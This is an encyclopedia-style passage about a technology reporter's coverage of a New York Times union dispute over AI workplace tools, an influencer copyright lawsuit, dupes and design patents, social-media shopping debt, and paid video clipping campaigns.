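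Sato (2026), in *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times*, explains the complaint through two tools. One of them, DX, measures software engineers' output and their use of AI. Ben Harnett, an engineer who chairs the union's committee on generative AI, told her that management had introduced DX to study the company as a whole but had begun applying its benchmarks to individuals. He said managers were telling people in disciplinary meetings that they had made too few pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) compared with an industry standard. Harnett called this "a de facto quota". A count of pull requests is a crude measure, because a single request might fix a typo or contain weeks of work.

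The second tool, Glean, lets employees search internal documents and emails by asking questions. The union feared that a manager could use it to ask about one person's work, including unfinished drafts and comments. The union also suspected, from the style and format of disciplinary notices, that managers had used Glean to write them. That is thin evidence, but if managers did rely on Glean for discipline, the falsehoods that Harnett said it produces would make the practice worse.

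Harnett wanted employees to have a say in how the company used AI, but the union was not trying to ban it. On March 26, April 22 and May 6, the union asked about past, present and planned uses of AI and their effects on jobs, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026). Danielle Rhoades Ha, a *Times* spokesperson, told Sato that the company disagreed with how the grievances described its conduct. She said it would answer them through the normal contractual process and respond to the information request "in due course", as it had with more than 80 others.

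The *Times* did not answer Sato's specific questions about DX and Glean, so nearly everything in her article about how managers used them comes from the union. She attributes those claims carefully and keeps her own opinion out of the story. She also notes that the newspaper uses AI for journalism, for example to search millions of documents about Jeffrey Epstein.

A separate union, the Times Guild, was negotiating a new contract for about 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff. It wanted a human behind every AI tool, clear labels on journalism that used AI, and a share of any money from deals to train AI models on the newspaper's work. According to Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026), the union's leaders had called management's AI standards too vague in April, after a freelance book reviewer's use of AI led to plagiarism. The Columbia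 Journalism Review reported that members took newspapers stenciled in red with "REAL A.I. GUARDRAILS" to an all-company meeting. The outcome of the Tech Guild's grievances and labor charge remains unclear.

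## Reporting on influencers, online shopping and paid clips

In a short post, Sato explained how Etsy stood to gain from Share & Save, a program that reduced a seller's fees by 4 percent of the order total when the buyer came through the seller's personalized link. Many Etsy sellers also sell on other sites, and the discount gave them a reason to send customers to Etsy instead. In her longer stories on the creator economy, the business of earning money from content posted online, she also looks at who earns what.

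### The "sad beige" lawsuit

Amazon influencers earn money through affiliate links. In MPR News' *Can a vibe be intellectual property?* (2024), Sato put the usual commission at 3 to 10 percent, with occasional bonuses of up to 20 percent. Influencers collect the products they recommend on an Amazon page called a storefront. A shopper who buys pots and pans from one storefront probably won't buy them again from another, so two influencers who promote the same products compete for the same commissions.

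In April 2024 an Amazon influencer, Sydney Nicole Gifford, sued another, Alyssa Sheil, in federal court in Texas. Sato came across a short news article about the case and visited both women, Sheil near Austin and Gifford outside Minneapolis. In *Bad influence*, Sato (2024) wrote that at Gifford's house it was as if she had never left Sheil's. Nearly everything in both houses was white, black, cream or beige, and she recognized some of the same furniture.

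The two had met twice when both lived in Austin, in late 2022 and early 2023, to support each other's businesses. Sheil felt excluded at the second meeting and blocked Gifford on social media. About ten months later, Gifford said, followers began telling her that Sheil's posts looked like hers. Gifford registered her posts with the US Copyright Office, which few influencers do, and sent Sheil demands to stop.

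Gifford's complaint accused Sheil of infringing her copyright in dozens of posts. The exhibits included nearly 70 pages of side-by-side screenshots. In one pair, Gifford swept back her hair to model gold bow-shaped earrings, and Sheil posted similar photos of the same earrings a few days later. Gifford also accused Sheil of misappropriating her likeness by imitating her hair, makeup and manner of speaking, and said that Sheil had gotten a similar flower tattoo in the same place.

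Sheil denied copying anything and said Gifford had copied her. Her lawyers wrote that it was "difficult to fathom" how anyone could confuse Sheil, a Black Latina, with a white woman. Gifford, who identifies as white Hispanic, told Sato she had never brought race into the case and was disgusted that Sheil's side had.

The copyright claim was difficult because Sheil had made her own pictures of the same products in similar settings rather than reposting Gifford's. Alexandra Roberts, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Sato that protection for such simple images is thin and that a copy would have to be almost identical to infringe. Blake Reid of the University of Colorado Boulder said that Gifford first had to show "there is creativity going on here that was copied". Longreads' *Bad Influence* (2024) also highlighted this remark.

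Reid compared the case to one about a famous photograph of Michael Jordan leaping toward a basket. The photographer, Co Rentmeester, sued Nike in 2015 over a later picture with a similar leap, and lost. Copyright protected only his creative choices, such as the camera angle and shutter speed, not Jordan's pose. By that reasoning, Gifford could not own the idea of showing off earrings by sweeping back her hair, but she might own a particular way of framing and lighting the shot.

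Gifford also had to show that Sheil had copied her. Sheil said their posts overlapped because Amazon tells influencers what to promote. Before big sales, it sends them spreadsheets of hundreds of thousands of discounted products, and Sheil said a knit set in one of the disputed posts had been on such a list. Gifford replied that she had chosen every product herself, at various times of the year. An influencer not involved in the suit, whom Sato calls K., said Amazon also sends her weekly recommendations and that influencers like her tend to pick from the top few search results.

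Gifford gave Sato a chart of her earnings. While Sheil was posting similar content, Gifford's commissions had fallen by as much as "a little less than half" in months that had historically been her best. The drop fits Gifford's account, but she compiled the data herself, and a change in Amazon's rates or in what TikTok recommended could also have caused it.

Sato thought the two women might have ended up with similar content without either copying the other. TikTok and Instagram reward posts that resemble successful ones, which gives influencers whose income depends on views a strong reason to make them. She also noticed that some of the paired videos looked alike in a single frame but had little in common when played in full. This doesn't rule out deliberate copying, and she wrote that the answer was probably unknowable without Sheil's browsing history. She told MPR News that she couldn't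 read anyone's mind, but said a win for Gifford could lead to many similar lawsuits, which she didn't think people would want.

A judge let the case proceed in November 2024, but it never went to trial. On May 28, 2025, Gifford dropped all her claims with prejudice, which means she cannot bring them again, according to Clark Hill's *Surprise, Surprise* (2025). Sheil paid nothing. Sheil's lawyer told Sato, in *The ‘beige Amazon influencer’ lawsuit is headed for dismissal*, that metadata proved Sheil had taken a disputed photo of a black leather jacket five days before Gifford took hers. That undermines one of Gifford's examples but has little bearing on the dozens of others.

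Gifford said she could not afford a trial and wanted to focus on her family, according to ABA Journal's *Influencer who sued rival for alleged copycat styling and 'aesthetic' has dropped*. No court decided whether copyright protects an influencer's style. Sheil had spent more than a year defending herself against a claim that most of Sato's experts thought was weak.

### Dupes and design patents

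Many of the products that Gifford and Sheil promoted were imitations. Sato mentions $800 armchairs modeled on a Jean Royère design whose originals had sold for $460,000 at auction. In July 2025 she published a feature about dupes, cheaper products that closely resemble better-known ones. Her examples include copies of a skort that Taylor Swift made famous and the "Wirkin", Walmart's version of the Hermès Birkin bag.

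An extract in Longreads' *Knock It Off* (2025) explains why the word "dupe" sells. Buyers of a dupe feel that they have discovered a secret and outwitted a company that charges too much, whereas buying an "imitation" means settling for less. Retailers have noticed, and Whole Foods has called its house-brand foods dupes on TikTok. Influencers can make a career out of recommending dupes.

Sato does not treat all copying as harmful. Lipstick makers have long imitated each other's shades, which helps customers when a company discontinues a favorite. After the Second World War, Japanese craftsmen carefully recreated American clothes that young shoppers could not afford, and some people think their versions were better. Small designers fare worse. As guest host of The Vergecast, The Verge's podcast, Sato interviewed Cassey Ho, a fitness YouTuber whose athletic wear line eventually attracts copycats.

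Copyright and trademark law are often little help to a brand that wants to stop a dupe, since a dupe doesn't carry the original's logo. Sato reported that brands were increasingly turning to design patents, which protect how a product looks rather than how it works.

Deckers, which makes UGG boots, tried this tactic against Quince, an online retailer that sold a similar shearling ankle boot. Deckers sued in 2023, partly over "trade dress", a product appearance that customers associate with a particular maker. In October 2025 the judge ruled that the designs were too common in the footwear industry to qualify as trade dress, according to The Fashion Law's *Deckers v. Quince* (2026). That left a claim over one design patent on the Classic Ultra Mini boot.

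On June 15, 2026, the jury found that Quince's boot infringed the patent but that the patent was invalid, so Quince won. Sato wrote in a post on The Verge that the verdict "stress-tests that tactic". She also described the case as having come to a close, but litigation continued. The judge denied Deckers a new trial in September, and Deckers appealed on October 5.

A design patent therefore helps a brand only if the design was new enough to deserve one, which is hard to judge for a boot in a traditional style. The verdict doesn't show that design patents are useless against dupes in general. In Knobbe Martens' *Ben Katzenellenbogen Discusses Deckers v. Quince UGG Design Patent Trial*, a patent lawyer points out that the jury did not have to explain why it found the patent invalid, and he reads the verdict as neither an endorsement nor a rejection of dupes.

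### The people who buy

The dupes feature is part of The Verge's series *How the creator economy destroyed the internet*. In the series introduction, The Verge argues that platforms pay creators so little that every major creator ends up selling products. For example, MrBeast is one of YouTube's biggest stars, but his YouTube business lost $110 million in 2024, and The Verge describes his videos as marketing for his chocolate bars.

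Sato's second feature for the series, published in December 2025, is about the customers. For *Stop, Shop, and Scroll* she interviewed people who had bought too much, people who made a living from recommending things, and some who had done both:

- Elysia Berman began buying what her phone showed her during the pandemic lockdown, including a green top, although she almost always wears black. By 2023 she had balances of $4,000 to $8,000 on each of four credit cards and four buy-now-pay-later services, as well as several loans. She owed more than $50,000 in all.
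- Christina Mychaskiw, a pharmacist, left school in 2014 with $120,000 in student debt and spent hundreds of dollars every weekend. She once bought boots that cost more than her monthly rent. In 2019 she stopped shopping for about seven months.
- Antoinette Hocbo used to work in marketing and knew its tricks. She still bought a $199 online Pilates course, a used iPad and a lip stain that she gets angry about whenever she uses it.
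- Chessie Domrongchai reviewed makeup for 40,000 YouTube subscribers and owned at least $10,000 worth of it. She came to find the overconsumption "disgusting" and now scrubs the brand names off her bottles.

Cassandra Silva tries to use up her makeup before buying more, as part of an online community devoted to "Project Pan". Her spreadsheet for 2024 shows that she bought A$2,858 worth and finished A$1,654 worth, so her stock was still growing. To get through 23 lip products that year, she reapplied them 15 to 20 times a day. Silva joked that all her problems with buying makeup had carried over into using it up.

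Sato concludes that blaming influencers is too easy. Platforms profit from shopping, and TikTok lets anyone earn commissions on sales. Viewers also reward videos about new purchases. Connor Chase, who posts about menswear, is sure that his views would soar if he started buying new designer clothes. Brooke Erin Duffy, who studies influencers at Cornell University, said that most creators don't earn a living wage. Berman paid off her debt in May 2025, partly with money TikTok paid her for videos. Even advice against shopping can advertise products. Viewers of a video about escaping compulsive shopping asked where Berman had gotten her necklace.

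The feature is better evidence of how influencers sell than of how many people they put into debt. The headline of beSpacific's summary, *Social Media's Relentless Shopping Machine Has Created an Army of Debt-Laden Buyers*, is alarming, but Berman is the only interviewee whose debt clearly grew out of social media. Mychaskiw's student loans came first, and she saw the expensive boots in a TV show. Sato cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 62 percent of adults on TikTok said they used it to find product reviews and recommendations, but she cites no data on how much they spend or borrow.

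### Paid clips

In May 2026 Sato reported on a kind of promotion that is harder to recognize than an influencer's. Clipping means paying people to post short excerpts of longer videos from many accounts, often without saying that they are paid. According to Sato, in *The clippening*, it works roughly like this:

1. A client, such as a podcast, a TV show or a politician, lists a campaign on a clipping service, with a rate and a few rules.
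2. Clippers cut the most exciting or shocking moments out of the client's videos and post them on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, competing with hundreds or thousands of others.
3. The client pays for views, so clips that nobody watches cost it nothing.

*The Dan Bongino Show*, a former FBI deputy director's podcast, offered $150 per 100,000 views on a service called Clipping. A message on Discord listed the budget as $2,000, enough for about 1.3 million views. The rate for *RuPaul's Drag Race* was $175.

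Anthony Fujiwara, Clipping's founder, told Sato that 62,000 clippers used his service and earned $3,000 a month on average. Sato reports the average without questioning it, but it probably covers only the most active clippers, if it is accurate at all. If it covered all 62,000, clients would be paying $186 million a month, which would require about 124 billion monthly views at Bongino's rate.

Viewers usually can't tell that a clip is paid for because it looks like any other post. Most of the accounts are anonymous, and some used to post other content. One Instagram account that used to show calligraphy now posts sponsored *Call of Duty* clips. Many campaigns don't ask for disclosure. Bongino's campaign required only a hashtag with his name. The instructions for Michael Carbonara, a congressional candidate in Florida, told clippers to leave out anything critical of Trump. They didn't mention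 a disclaimer, which federal election rules require on paid digital content.

One campaign did require the tag "#sponsored". Sato wrote that Perplexity, an AI search company, had launched it in April on Vyro, a clipping service that MrBeast started. The campaign paid $1.20 per thousand views for clips of Joe Rogan and his guests talking about AI. Perplexity sponsors Rogan's podcast. Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesperson, told Sato that the company "has no knowledge" of Vyro. He stopped replying when she asked him to confirm that Perplexity had not run or authorized any clipping campaigns. Vyro referred her to another company, Evangelist, which declined to comment.

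After publication, Dwyer said it was "not accurate" that Perplexity had launched the campaign. Sato reported this in a follow-up post and asked who had launched it. Her evidence shows that someone offered money for clips carrying Perplexity's name, but not who provided the money. An agency or another middleman could have set up the campaign without the spokesperson knowing. Sato should have written in the feature that the campaign promoted Perplexity and left open who launched it, as she did in the follow-up.

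Sato doubts that clips build a lasting audience. One Rogan clip from the campaign had 272,000 views, which would cost about $326 at the advertised rate, but only about 700 likes and 14 comments. Braden Peters, a Kick streamer known as Clavicular, said that more than 1,600 clippers had brought him over 2 billion views between March and April, but he had about 337,000 followers on Kick. Sato also worries that if only the excerpt matters, creators have less and less reason to make the full version.

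People in the business told The Rebooting, a newsletter about media companies, that this is just marketing. Chad Mumm, president of the golf media company Pro Shop Holdings, said many fans follow a show only through clips, and that he sells sponsorships on those clips. One of his shows has 23,000 YouTube subscribers, but its clips get nearly 3.5 million views a week. Mitchell Jackson, Peters's publicist, said clips can't make people like someone who doesn't interest them.

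Mumm makes a good case that clips can be a product in their own right, a point Sato underrates. But he is talking about clips his company posts openly, and his argument doesn't justify paying strangers to pose as fans. In the same article, James Del, who helps creators make money from newsletters and podcasts, said "You can't pay for play" in defense of disclosure.

### Her own videos

Sato admits in *The clippening* that she makes short videos about her features for TikTok viewers who mostly won't read them. She told Lindsay that she used to spend a long time recording and editing each video and get about 500 views. Her videos did better once she made them faster and more casually. Most now take 15 to 20 minutes, with a limit of 30, so she loses little if one flops. She has decided it may be enough for people to hear about a story, since even her friends don't always read her stories and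 people who hear about one can tell others.

Sato complains that news influencers present reporters' work without having done the reporting or knowing enough to explain it. Some use her article as a backdrop while they talk. She thinks journalists have been "ceding ground" to them. Since she began posting regularly, her followers have tagged her under other people's videos to point out that she was the original reporter. Sato also covered the Luigi Mangione hearings, which a handful of supporters from his online following attended with press passes issued by New York City.

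Sato finds it funny when people call her a creator. She thinks reporters' advantage on TikTok is how they do their job, so she would rather stand out from influencers than imitate them. She earns nothing from her videos, but her employer has some involvement in the business she covers. *Bad influence* carries a notice that Vox Media may earn a commission on purchases made through The Verge's links.

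Viewers don't always make the distinction either. When Sato posted a video complaining that creators were using her reporting without credit, someone asked where her blouse was from.
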